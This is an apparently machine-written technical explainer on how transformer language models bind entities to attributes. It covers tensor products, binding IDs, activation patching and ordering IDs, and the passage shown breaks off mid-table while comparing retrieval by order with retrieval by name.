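# How Trained Transformers Bind Entities to Attributes: Testing for Structured Binding

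## The binding problem and the schemes that could solve it

In the study of brains and neural networks, binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity. A reader of the phrase "the green square and the blue circle" learns which colors and shapes are present, and also that the square is green and the circle is blue. The binding problem is the question of how a system can represent these pairings when it stores everything as a pattern of numbers or firing neurons.

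The binding problem comes from neuroscience and psychology, which ask how the brain joins a colour, a shape and a movement into one seen object. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) report that Rosenblatt pointed out a simple version for artificial networks in 1961. They argue that the networks of their day generalised poorly beyond their training data because they could not bind information flexibly.

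The transformer, the network design behind language models, has no component dedicated to binding, yet a large enough model will usually name the right colour when asked about the square. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) investigated how models do this internally. Some of the candidate mechanisms came from cognitive scientists and engineers who, decades before language models, worked out in theory how vectors could represent pairs.

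### Why a sum of concepts loses the pairs

Much research on the insides of neural networks starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set out, each concept has its own vector, meaning a list of numbers, and a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors together. Take vectors of only two numbers:

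green g = (2, 1), blue b = (0, 3), square s = (1, 1), circle c = (1, −1)

The green square and the blue circle then come to

(g + s) + (b + c) = (3, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 4)

and the blue square and the green circle to

(b + s) + (g + c) = (1, 4) + (3, 0) = (4, 4).

Using other numbers or longer vectors would not help, because addition ignores grouping, so (a + b) + (c + d) always equals (a + c) + (b + d). In *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) attribute what the field calls the superposition catastrophe to this identity. No later processing, however powerful, can recover the grouping, because it will produce the same answer for any two scenes with the same vector. The problem arises only with two or more objects. A lone green square is unambiguous as g + s, which is one reason the linear picture can work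 well for a long time before anyone notices the gap. McCoy and colleagues point out that word order raises the same difficulty, since a plain sum gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code.

### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. A layer reads from it by a linear projection, in which each number the layer takes in is a weighted sum of the vector's components, and writes to it by adding its result. The vector has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

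Only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector x by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The head compares the query at token i with the key at token j by their dot product, then turns the scores into weights A that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

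It averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a further learned matrix W_O, and adds it to the stream at token i:

x_i ← x_i + W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

In most language models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separable from what it copies. This matters for binding because a head can find a token by one property, such as "square", and copy another, such as "green".

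Layers read linearly, so later layers can easily detect a fact that lies along a fixed direction in the vector. Researchers use the same property when they train linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact, such as whether the scene contains green, from a weighted sum of the vector's components.

### One vector per pair, or a shared tag

The simplest solution is to give every combination its own vector. The scene becomes v(green square) + v(blue circle), which differs from v(blue square) + v(green circle) as long as the four vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But the number of vectors grows quickly. Eight colours and eight shapes need 64 vectors instead of 16, and adding eight sizes makes it 512 instead of 24. A long vector has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so fitting them in is less of a problem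 than learning them. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, because a model would have to learn an independent representation for every word in every position. Such a model would also have no basis for representing a new combination.

A tag gets around this. Suppose the network adds an arbitrary vector t₁ to both members of the first pair, and t₂ to both members of the second:

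g + t₁ and s + t₁; b + t₂ and c + t₂

To find the colour of the square, the network reads the tag on "square", finds a colour with the same tag, and copies it. The tags carry no information about colours or shapes, so they work equally well for pairs that never occurred in training. Feng and Steinhardt write the scheme as f_E(e) + b_E(k) for an entity e and f_A(a) + b_A(k) for an attribute a, where k is the number of the pair, which they call a binding ID. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) can differ, as long as the network matches them.

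Added tags work only while the tagged vectors stay in separate places. Adding all four vectors together gives g + s + b + c + 2t₁ + 2t₂, regardless of which colour went with which shape. A scheme that packs both pairs into one vector therefore has to combine the members of a pair by something other than addition.

### Tensor products

Multiplication does the job, and the classic proposal is the tensor product representation of Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. It describes any structure as a set of roles, the places in the structure, and fillers, the items that occupy them. To bind a filler f to a role r, the scheme takes their outer product f ⊗ r, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is f_i r_j. The whole structure is the sum of these grids:

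M = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

The colours are the fillers and the shapes are the roles. With the vectors used above, g ⊗ s is a grid with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and b ⊗ c has rows (0, 0) and (3, −3). Their sum M has rows (2, 2) and (4, −2). Swapping the colours changes the rows of M to (2, −2) and (4, 2), so the two scenes no longer have the same representation.

Recovering the filler of a given role is called unbinding. For each role r_i it uses an unbinding vector u_i, chosen so that r_i · u_i = 1 and r_j · u_i = 0 for every other role r_j. Multiplying M by u_i then wipes out every term but one:

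M u_i = Σ_j f_j (r_j · u_i) = f_i

For "square" the unbinding vector is (½, ½), and M times (½, ½) gives (2, 1), which is exactly the vector for green. Smolensky proved that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the roles in use are linearly independent and each role has a single filler. Representing n linearly independent roles requires vectors with at least n components.

A network might skip computing u_i and multiply by the role vector r_i itself. If the roles are perpendicular, this returns the right filler, up to a scale factor. Otherwise, the result also includes the fillers of other roles, each with a weight of (r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i) relative to the correct filler. If square were (1, 0) and circle were (1, 1), that weight would be 1, and the query "square" would return an equal mix of green and blue. The unbinding vector for square, (1, −1), would still return only green.

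The choice of roles matters as much as the multiplication, and here the tensor product can fail outright. Let the roles be "colour" and "shape", which seems natural enough. The scene is then

(green + blue) ⊗ colour + (square + circle) ⊗ shape

and the pairs have vanished again. Smolensky gives the same warning with letters: if the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", superposing ab on cd gives the same total as superposing ad on cb. Making each item's partner its role avoids the confusion, and that is what the worked example does. It breaks down in turn when a scene holds two squares, because the query "square" then returns the sum of their colours. A third option gives each object a role of its own:

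(g + s) ⊗ r₁ + (b + c) ⊗ r₂

Here r₁ serves the same purpose as the tag t₁, but r₁ survives the summation that destroyed the tag because it is multiplied in rather than added. Answering a question about the square now requires first finding the role that goes with "square" and then reading the colour in that role.

### Products that keep the vector short

Outer products grow. Binding two vectors of 4,096 numbers gives a grid of almost 17 million, and binding a third multiplies that by 4,096 again. Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are engineered systems that keep every vector at one fixed length D, by compressing the outer product. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, set out how the main ones do it. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the grid:

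(a ⊙ b)_j = a_j b_j

Circular convolution, the operation in Plate's holographic reduced representations, sums the grid along diagonals that wrap around its edges:

(a ⊛ b)_j = Σ_k b_k a_((j−k) mod D), with k running from 0 to D − 1

Either operation separates the two scenes even with vectors of two numbers, as a direct calculation shows.

| Scheme, all in one code | Green square and blue circle | Result | Result with the colours exchanged |
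|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | g + s + b + c | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Added tags | g + s + b + c + 2t₁ + 2t₂ | (4, 4) + 2t₁ + 2t₂ | the same |
| Tensor product | g ⊗ s + b ⊗ c | rows (2, 2), (4, −2) | rows (2, −2), (4, 2) |
| Elementwise product | g ⊙ s + b ⊙ c | (2, −2) | (2, 2) |
| Circular convolution | g ⊛ s + b ⊛ c | (0, 6) | (4, 2) |

Getting the colour back out is harder than telling the scenes apart. If every component is +1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so elementwise multiplication undoes itself:

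s ⊙ (g ⊙ s + b ⊙ c) = g + s ⊙ b ⊙ c

The first term is the answer and the second is noise. A clean-up step compares the noisy result with a stored list of known vectors and picks the closest. For circular convolution, the inverse operation is circular correlation, which recovers a from the bound vector z = a ⊛ b by computing a_j ≈ Σ_k b_k z_((k+j) mod D). The recovered vector is only approximate, even when z holds a single pair.

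All this requires long vectors. Two random vectors with thousands of components are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so the noise term resembles nothing on the list. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, built such a list for 2,996 concepts from random vectors of 4,096 components, each +1 or −1, and found an average cosine similarity of 0 ± 0.02 between pairs. Random vectors with only two components are often far from perpendicular, so unbinding from the last two rows of the table would be guesswork.

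Binding by these products also yields a vector that is nearly orthogonal to the vectors it combines. In the notation of *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, where * stands for binding, (a * b) · a is zero, while (a + b) · a is greater than zero. The vector for a bound green square therefore has almost no component along the direction for green alone. A search for that direction in a network could miss every green thing that the network had bound in this way.

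### Separate vectors at separate tokens

So far, the pairs have had to share one vector. A transformer doesn't have this constraint, because it keeps a vector for every token. An attention head can copy "green" onto the token "square" and "blue" onto the token "circle". Plain addition then keeps the pairs distinct, with g + s at "square" and b + c at "circle". Tags can also stay at the tokens where the network attached them.

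In Smolensky's terms, this is still a tensor product, though a trivial one. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the outer product puts each filler in its own column, much as a computer stores values in separate registers. Greff and colleagues note the same equivalence. The definition covers almost any orderly storage, so the claim that transformers use tensor products has little content until someone names the roles and shows what a single vector holds.

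How much difference do separate vectors make? Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured it in image models, where a transformer keeps one token for each patch of the picture and a summary token for the whole. They generated pictures of 18 coloured shapes each, using eight colours and eight shapes, and described every picture in two ways. The feature code F has 16 yes-or-no entries for the colours and shapes that appear, and the object code O has 64 entries for the combinations that appear. They define binding information as the amount by which a representation Z reduces uncertainty about the object code:

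I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. On the test pictures, H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0, so a list of features does not determine most of the pairings. The best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary token of DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision model, and 92.2% from the full set of patch tokens.

Part of that gap is expected, because hundreds of patch vectors can hold far more information than one summary vector, and a patch that shows a single object contains no others to confuse it with. The comparison still confirms that a transformer can keep most pairings available without superposing them. It also shows that the difficulty begins when one vector has to represent several objects.

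### What a test has to establish

A test of binding has to determine whether some part of the model contains information about which attribute belongs to which entity, whether the model uses that information, and what form it takes.

The presence of binding information is the easiest to show and the least informative. The pixels of a picture contain all of its binding information, and so does the word order of a sentence, so a strong enough probe could do the binding itself, and its success would not show that the model had done it. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because any probe's prediction error is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe underestimates how much information is present. Even a successful probe may pick up information that the model's later layers never use, a limit that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

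Researchers test whether a model uses something by changing it and seeing how the answers change. The standard method is activation patching. As Feng and Steinhardt describe it, researchers run the model on one context, say "the green square and the blue circle", and save its activations, the vectors it computes at every token and layer. They do the same with a second context, say "the red square and the yellow circle". They then replace the activations at just one token in the first run with those from the second, and ask for the colour of the square. If patching the token "green" changes the answer to "red", that token supplied the colour. Feng and Steinhardt also kept the activations at later context tokens at their original values, because the patch would otherwise change them too and make the result harder to interpret.

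Such a patch still shows only where the model stores a colour. Testing for binding requires an intervention that changes which colour goes with which shape but leaves all four features unchanged.

Form is the hardest of the three, but the kind of probe that succeeds gives a first hint. On the summary token, Huang and colleagues compared linear probes with quadratic ones, which can also weigh products of two components. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of the binding information beyond what the features explain, and quadratic probes recovered 37.9%. This counts against a plain colour-times-shape code g ⊗ s + b ⊗ c, because a linear probe could read "green square" from it. A code with one role per object fits better. In that code, green and square may share either r₁ or r₂, depending on an arbitrary order. The codes for these two arrangements add up to the same total as the codes for the two arrangements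 of the exchanged scene, so no linear probe can accept the first pair and reject the second. A quadratic probe can, by multiplying two readings. Many other codes would also need a quadratic probe, so the result is stronger evidence against the colour-times-shape code than for the code with roles.

Interventions can be more specific because the schemes predict different effects. If the network adds tags, adding t₂ − t₁ to the vector at "square" should make the model call the square blue, and the same difference should work for any other pair of objects. If it stores a separate vector for every pair, there is no common difference to add. If it packs a tensor product into one vector, subtracting g ⊗ s and adding b ⊗ s should make the model call the green square blue without changing what it says about the circle.

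## Swapping activations and shifting binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt tested language models for added tags in 2023. They first patched activations at single words to find where a model stores its bindings. They then estimated the difference between two tags and added it to the activations, to see whether the entities would swap attributes in the model's answers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) applies the same method to the queries and keys of attention heads. The original experiments used older models, all released in 2023. Most of the results come from Meta's LLaMA-30B, and the rest from other LLaMA sizes, the Pythia family and Tulu-13B.

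### The capitals task

The main task, CAPITALS, begins with a short context that includes the sentences "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". The prompt then asks which city Bob lives in and starts the answer, so the model only has to supply "Bangkok". The names are the entities and the countries are the attributes. Every name, country and capital is a single token.

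The test requires that any name can be paired with any country. A model stores facts from training, such as Paris being the capital of France, in its weights, which are the same for every prompt. Where Alice lives changes from one context to the next, so the model has to represent it in the activations it computes for each prompt. If the context were instead about green grass and a blue sky, the model could answer questions about it without binding anything, and patching "green" might change nothing. A patched context also still has a right answer, because Alice could just as well live in Thailand.

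Scoring the answers takes some care, because a model can favour one city whatever the question. Suppose it gives these log probabilities, where values closer to zero mean a likelier answer:

| Question | Paris | Bangkok | Paris, calibrated | Bangkok, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Alice live? | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| Where does Bob live? | −2.5 | −0.3 | −0.65 | +0.35 |

Bangkok has the higher raw score both times, so counting top answers would give an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. But the question clearly affects the scores, since Paris does much better when the question is about Alice. To correct for the bias, Feng and Steinhardt take the median score of the first-listed person's city over 100 contexts and all questions, do the same for the second-listed person's city, and subtract each median from the matching city's score before comparing the two.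 In the table, the medians are −1.85 and −0.65, and both answers are correct after subtraction.

The calibration doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't introduce them into the predictions. But it does make the model look more accurate. A score of 0.99 means that the question shifts the probabilities in the right direction in 99% of cases, and the model might print the right city much less often.

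### Patching a name or a country

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several names for activation patching, which Feng and Steinhardt call causal mediation analysis. For example, the patch might come from a context in which Carol is in the capital of Italy and Dave is in the capital of Japan.

If the model uses tags, the activations at "France" contain the country and the tag of the first pair. "Italy" was also in the first pair of its own context, so it has the same tag. Patching "Italy" over "France" should therefore make the model answer Rome for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, meaning that each token's activations hold one item and one tag, and a researcher can replace them without changing the rest.

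LLaMA-30B behaved this way. After the patch, it assigned a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about the first name, and its answer about the second name stayed the same. When the researchers patched the name and the country together, the model answered a question about the new name with the new country's capital. When asked about the old name, which the patched context no longer contained, it assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities.

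After the patch, the model links Alice to Italy. This counts against one of the simplest alternatives, that an attention head copies "Carol" onto the token "Italy". In that case, the patched "Italy" would have matched Carol, leaving Alice without a country. Whatever links Alice to Italy must therefore be something both contexts share.

Feng and Steinhardt froze the later context tokens, here "Bob" and "Thailand", so the patch could affect only the question tokens. Their experiments therefore show where the model stores its bindings after reading the context, but not how it computes them.

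The token immediately after a name also encoded binding information, so the researchers treated the name and the next token as one unit in all their experiments. Someone who patched only "Alice" would leave the old information in place at "lives", and could wrongly conclude from a weak effect that the model had no tags.

### Moving tokens past each other

Both "France" and "Italy" came first in their contexts, so they shared a position and possibly a tag. A model could match the first name with the first country using token positions alone. To separate the two explanations, Feng and Steinhardt made tokens appear to be at different positions.

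The LLaMA and Pythia models allow this because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Before an attention head compares the query at token m with the key at token n, the model rotates each by an amount that depends on its position:

score = (R_m W_Q x_m) · (R_n W_K x_n)

The matrices W_Q and W_K produce queries and keys, and R_m is the rotation for position m. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the tokens. The model applies the rotations inside each layer's attention and doesn't add them to the residual stream. Replacing R_n with R_n* therefore changes the token's position in the attention calculation from n to n* without editing its activations.

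Feng and Steinhardt moved the first name forward one step at a time and the second name back by the same amount, until they had traded places. They then did the same with the countries. If binding depended only on position, the answers should have reversed by the end. Moving the names made almost no difference, and moving the countries changed the probabilities slightly and gradually. Feng and Steinhardt call this position independence.

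The trend comes from a bias toward countries in later positions, which get higher scores whichever person the question is about. Subtracting the medians removes most of the problem, and the researchers also suggest giving all the countries the same apparent position. The cause of the bias is less clear. They suspect RoPE, which its inventors say lowers attention to distant tokens. But *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that RoPE does not guarantee this decay. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the decay is small and that, because tokens can only attend backwards, earlier tokens gain influence over many layers, which counteracts it.

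Position independence is a narrower result than its name suggests, because the intervention only changes where a token appears to be when later tokens attend to it. By then the model has already processed the context in its original order, and the activations may encode that order. So the tag could simply mean "first" or "second", which would make it what later researchers call an ordering ID.

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that a model with both properties must be using binding IDs. Factorizability lets a researcher attach any name or country to either tag, and position independence lets them swap the tokens' positions. With both, a researcher can build every combination of items, tags and positions, and the model's answer will depend only on which tags match. The argument depends on both properties holding, which the experiments confirm approximately, and it doesn't specify what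 form the tags take.

### Estimating and exchanging the tags

The additive hypothesis, f_A(a) + b_A(k) for an attribute, fills that gap. For "France" it gives

Z(France, first pair) = f_A(France) + b_A(0)

Z(France, second pair) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the country and leaves the difference between the tags:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

The difference should be the same for every country. In practice the activations also vary for other reasons, so Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples. They subtracted the mean activations at the first country from the mean at the second, and did the same for names to get Δ_E(1). The two countries in a sample don't need to match, because any country can appear in either position and their contents cancel in the average.

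Experiments of this kind cannot separate b_A(0) from the average content, because adding a vector to every tag and subtracting it from every country vector would leave all the activations the same. The individual tags therefore remain unknown, but exchanging two tags requires only the difference between them.

A small example shows the whole procedure. Let the vectors have four numbers, with the country in the first two and the tag in the last two. France is (2, 1, 0, 0) and Thailand is (0, 3, 0, 0). The first tag is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0, 1). Two contexts, one with France first and one with Thailand first, are enough to estimate the difference:

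mean at the second country = ½ [(0, 3, 0, 1) + (2, 1, 0, 1)] = (1, 2, 0, 1)

mean at the first country = ½ [(2, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 3, 1, 0)] = (1, 2, 1, 0)

Δ_A(1) = (0, 0, −1, 1)

Now take the context in which Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand. Adding the difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" gives

France: (2, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1) = (2, 1, 0, 1)

Thailand: (0, 3, 0, 1) − (0, 0, −1, 1) = (0, 3, 1, 0)

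The countries are unchanged, but their tags have been swapped. Alice still has the first pair's tag, which now belongs to Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok". Swapping the tags on the two names as well would give Alice the second tag, which now belongs to France, so the answer should return to "Paris". The arithmetic doesn't require content and tag to occupy separate coordinates, and in a real model they may not.

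Feng and Steinhardt call this a mean intervention. On LLaMA-30B, they measured calibrated accuracy against the original context, so an answer counts as correct if it fits the text as written:

| Intervention | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange tags on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange tags on the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
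| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on the names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The near-zero scores are much stronger evidence than scores of 0.5 would have been, because they mean the model consistently answered with the other person's city. If the intervention had only destroyed the tags, the model would have picked between the two cities at random. The random vectors had the same length as the estimated differences, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction and not on their length. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be surprising if each exchange worked by damaging the activations.

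These results rule out a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, but they don't quite prove that binding is purely additive. Suppose the model took the tensor product of each country vector a with one of two role vectors, r₀ or r₁. The difference between the two versions would be a ⊗ (r₁ − r₀), which depends on the country. Averaging over countries gives ā ⊗ (r₁ − r₀), where ā is the mean country vector. If country vectors have a lot in common, adding this average could still shift the part the model uses for matching, and the answers would flip in the same way.

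### When a shifted activation is unnatural

A mean intervention can also create activations that the model would never compute on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the shifted activations with those that occur naturally at the exchanged position. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The shifted activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other, even though this kind of intervention changes the model's answers very reliably.

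They also built a toy network in which this misleads a researcher. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Each class has two typical inputs. Each A input activates one of the first two units, B inputs activate neither, and the third unit is inactive for all four. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B inputs moves both of them into class A. For one of them, this happens only because the shift activates the third unit, so the network produces the expected answer through a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs.

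Grant and colleagues stress that such a gap does not by itself invalidate an intervention. For binding, the random-vector control shows that LLaMA-30B tolerates disturbances of the same size. A hidden route would also have to undo its effect when the researchers exchange both sets of tags. Neither check completely rules out a hidden route.

This objection applies less to the earlier patches, because every vector they insert comes from a real run of the model. The combination is still unnatural, because the frozen activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" come from a text that mentioned France but now follow a token that represents Italy.

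### Tags that the model never assigned

If tags are vectors, a researcher can also invent new ones. Feng and Steinhardt did this with LLaMA-13B, a smaller model that needed less computing power. From contexts with three pairs, they estimated the differences Δ(1) and Δ(2) between the first tag and the other two. Combinations of these two differences form a plane of candidate tags:

h(η, ν) = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

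They then took a context with two pairs and subtracted Δ(1) from the second name and country, which gave both pairs the same tag. Accuracy fell to chance. Next they added one point of the plane to the first pair and another to the second. If accuracy recovered, the two points worked as tags.

Most combinations worked, as long as the two points were far enough apart. The model could use tags between the natural ones, tags outside the triangle that the three natural ones form, and even tags with negative coefficients. When the points were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. The matching seems to be graded, with the model pairing each name with the country whose tag is most similar to its own. A model that matched exact labels from a fixed list would not behave like this.

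Feng and Steinhardt take this as evidence for a continuous binding subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream that the model reserves for tags. They speculate that attention heads compare the tags, since an attention score is a kind of similarity between two vectors. Their plane is only a two-dimensional slice of that subspace, and the experiment doesn't establish how many dimensions the full subspace has.

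### Other tasks and larger models

To test whether tags carry over from one task to another, the researchers took CAPITALS contexts with three pairs, subtracted the CAPITALS differences to erase the tags, and replaced them with differences estimated in a source task. Chance performance is 0.33.

| Source of the tag differences | What its contexts describe | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | People and the countries they live in | 0.88 |
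| PARALLEL | The same, with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| BIOS | People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | Nothing added back | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | Random directions | 0.31 |

PARALLEL is the most informative of these. In CAPITALS, each name shares a sentence with its country, so a tag might just mark which sentence a word is in. PARALLEL puts everything into one sentence and relies on the word "respectively", yet its tags work almost as well as the originals. SHAPES also changes the grammar, since the colours are the entities and the question is which shape has a given colour. BIOS does worst, probably because its attributes are whole sentences and no single token holds all the information. In a separate test on BIOS, patching a name worked but patching the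 first token of a biography did not. The transfer results still don't show whether the tags are arbitrary or encode order, since every task lists its pairs in a sequence.

Two further tasks tested the bindings in more demanding ways. In ONEHOP, the question lists the colours liked by the person living in Paris, the person living in Edinburgh, and so on. The model then has to name the colour that someone in the context likes by going from person to country to city to colour. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two questions without any intervention. Exchanging the tags on the countries reduced the scores to 0.25 and 0.28. With two possible answers, a complete reversal would give 0.27 and 0.21, so the model carried the exchanged bindings through nearly all of its later reasoning.

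The other task used sentences that bind three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The researchers held one term constant and exchanged tags between the other two. Accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after one exchange and at least 0.99 after both. Because one term was always the same, this is more like six versions of the two-term test than a test of whether a model can keep three varying terms together.

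To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used three name-country pairs and moved the tags round in a circle. If each name takes the tag of the next pair, Alice gets Bob's country. If each country takes the next tag, Bob gets Alice's country, so the answers shift in the opposite direction. The expected shift appeared in every sufficiently large model in both families and became more reliable as the models grew. The weak results in small models are hard to interpret, because a model that often fails the task has no dependable binding to shift. But Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a binding task and found that the mechanism emerged when the data were varied enough.

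### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt also found a case in which a model binds without tags. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative by giving a letter. The prompt defines the letters before the review, for example "C" for negative and "A" for positive, so the model has to bind each letter to its meaning as it reads. LLaMA-30B could not do the task in this unusual format, but Tulu-13B, a model with extra training in following instructions, could.

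The researchers prepared two contexts with the same options in the same order but with the letters swapped. They copied activations from one context to the other, starting at the end of each line and including more tokens each time. Copying the activations for just the last piece of the option word and the whitespace after it switched almost all the answers.

The text at those tokens is identical in both contexts. If the model used binding IDs, the activations there would contain the option and its pair's tag, which are also the same in both contexts, so copying them should have changed nothing. The letter itself must therefore be present at the option word. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It resembles the arrangement that the CAPITALS patches ruled out, in which one member of a pair carries a copy of the other.

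It is unclear what determines which of the two mechanisms a model uses. Word order can't be the whole explanation, because the first member of each pair is also available for copying in the CAPITALS task. The comparison changes the model as well as the task, so Tulu-13B's extra training may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a failed tag exchange does not show that a model has failed to bind, because the model may have stored the pair in a form that the exchange does not change.

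### What two or three pairs can show

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that the original experiments covered only two or three pairs, and says that they tested only retrieval of the last item in each group. The second criticism is true of CAPITALS but not of two other tasks. In SHAPES, the model has to give the shape, which comes before its colour, and in the three-term task it has to give names and countries as well as hobbies.

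The more serious limit is that two pairs allow only one wrong answer. If an intervention stopped Alice from matching France without linking her to anything else, the model might still answer Bangkok because it was the only city left. The circular shift with three pairs is a better test because it predicts which of two wrong answers the model will give.

Even with three pairs, the tags can be far apart. The experiments with invented tags suggest that binding starts to fail when tags are close together, and a model that reads about twenty people may not be able to keep all their tags far apart. In short lists, different ways of finding the answer can also easily give the same result. Alice's country is the one with her tag, the one in the first pair and the one that appeared alongside her name, so a correct answer doesn't show which of these the model used.

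## Telling retrieval by order from retrieval by name

The tags that Feng and Steinhardt swapped could be arbitrary labels, or they could number the pairs in order of appearance. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) that models keep such a number, called an ordering ID, and that changing it changes the answer. But a model could also find an answer by matching the name in the question, and most experiments cannot distinguish the two methods.

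### A direction for first, second and third

The prompts in this study list seven objects in lettered boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They end with "Box Z contains the", and the model should continue with "coffee". The boxes are the entities and the objects are their attributes.

Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box letter in the final question across 1,000 prompts. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes lined up along a single direction in the order the prompts had listed them. The researchers had not given PCA any information about that order.

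They then edited the activations for the first box. If z is its coordinate along the direction, the edit replaces it with

z + α(z + βv)

where β is the number of steps, v = 2.5 is the size of a step and α = 3 scales the whole edit. In the example with the coffee, the objects after it were stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Adding one to six steps made the model answer stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The edit could therefore move the answer all the way to the end of the list, but it repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain this by saying that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or jump over one. Averaged over many prompts, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place.

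The formula shifts the coordinate but also multiplies the original z by four. A cleaner second version of the experiment adds only the average difference between boxes in the first place and boxes in a later place, much like a mean intervention restricted to a few directions. The answers moved in the same way. The researchers found similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

### An order number is not a token position

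An order number is consistent with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved the tokens only after the model had computed its activations, so a number already stored at "Thailand" would have stayed the same.

Dai and colleagues ran three checks that the direction encodes this number and not a token position:

- They put filler such as "I see that" before the list. The coordinate had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The filler moves every token by the same amount, though, so this rules out only absolute position.
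- They inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. If a step moved the model's attention by a fixed number of tokens, it would now land on an "ah". The edited answers still moved to the next object.
- They repeated a dummy sentence about a box so that boxes in different places on the list had the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order.

In another control, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were unrelated, with the apple in one spot and Box E somewhere else. The coordinates of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated. The model seems to number items whether or not they belong together, so finding matching numbers with a probe does not show that the model represents a relation between them.

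The single-direction result also depends on the prompt being a simple list. A 2025 conference version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* adds prompts in which one box holds several objects. Predicting the order of all the objects in that box from its activations took more than 20 dimensions.

### When every explanation predicts the same answer

Pushing activations along an order direction shows that a model can use order when a researcher changes that signal, but not how much the model relies on order without that intervention.

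Ordinary patching cannot show this either. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam, and asks what Joe loves. A researcher replaces the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that differs only in asking about Ann, and the answer changes from "jam" to "ale". The patch may have carried Ann's place in the order (first), her name, or a pointer to the token "ale". All three lead to "ale", so the successful patch shows where the information is but not what form it takes.

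Gur-Arieh and colleagues solved this by pairing prompts so that each explanation predicts a different answer:

| | Original prompt | Prompt that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
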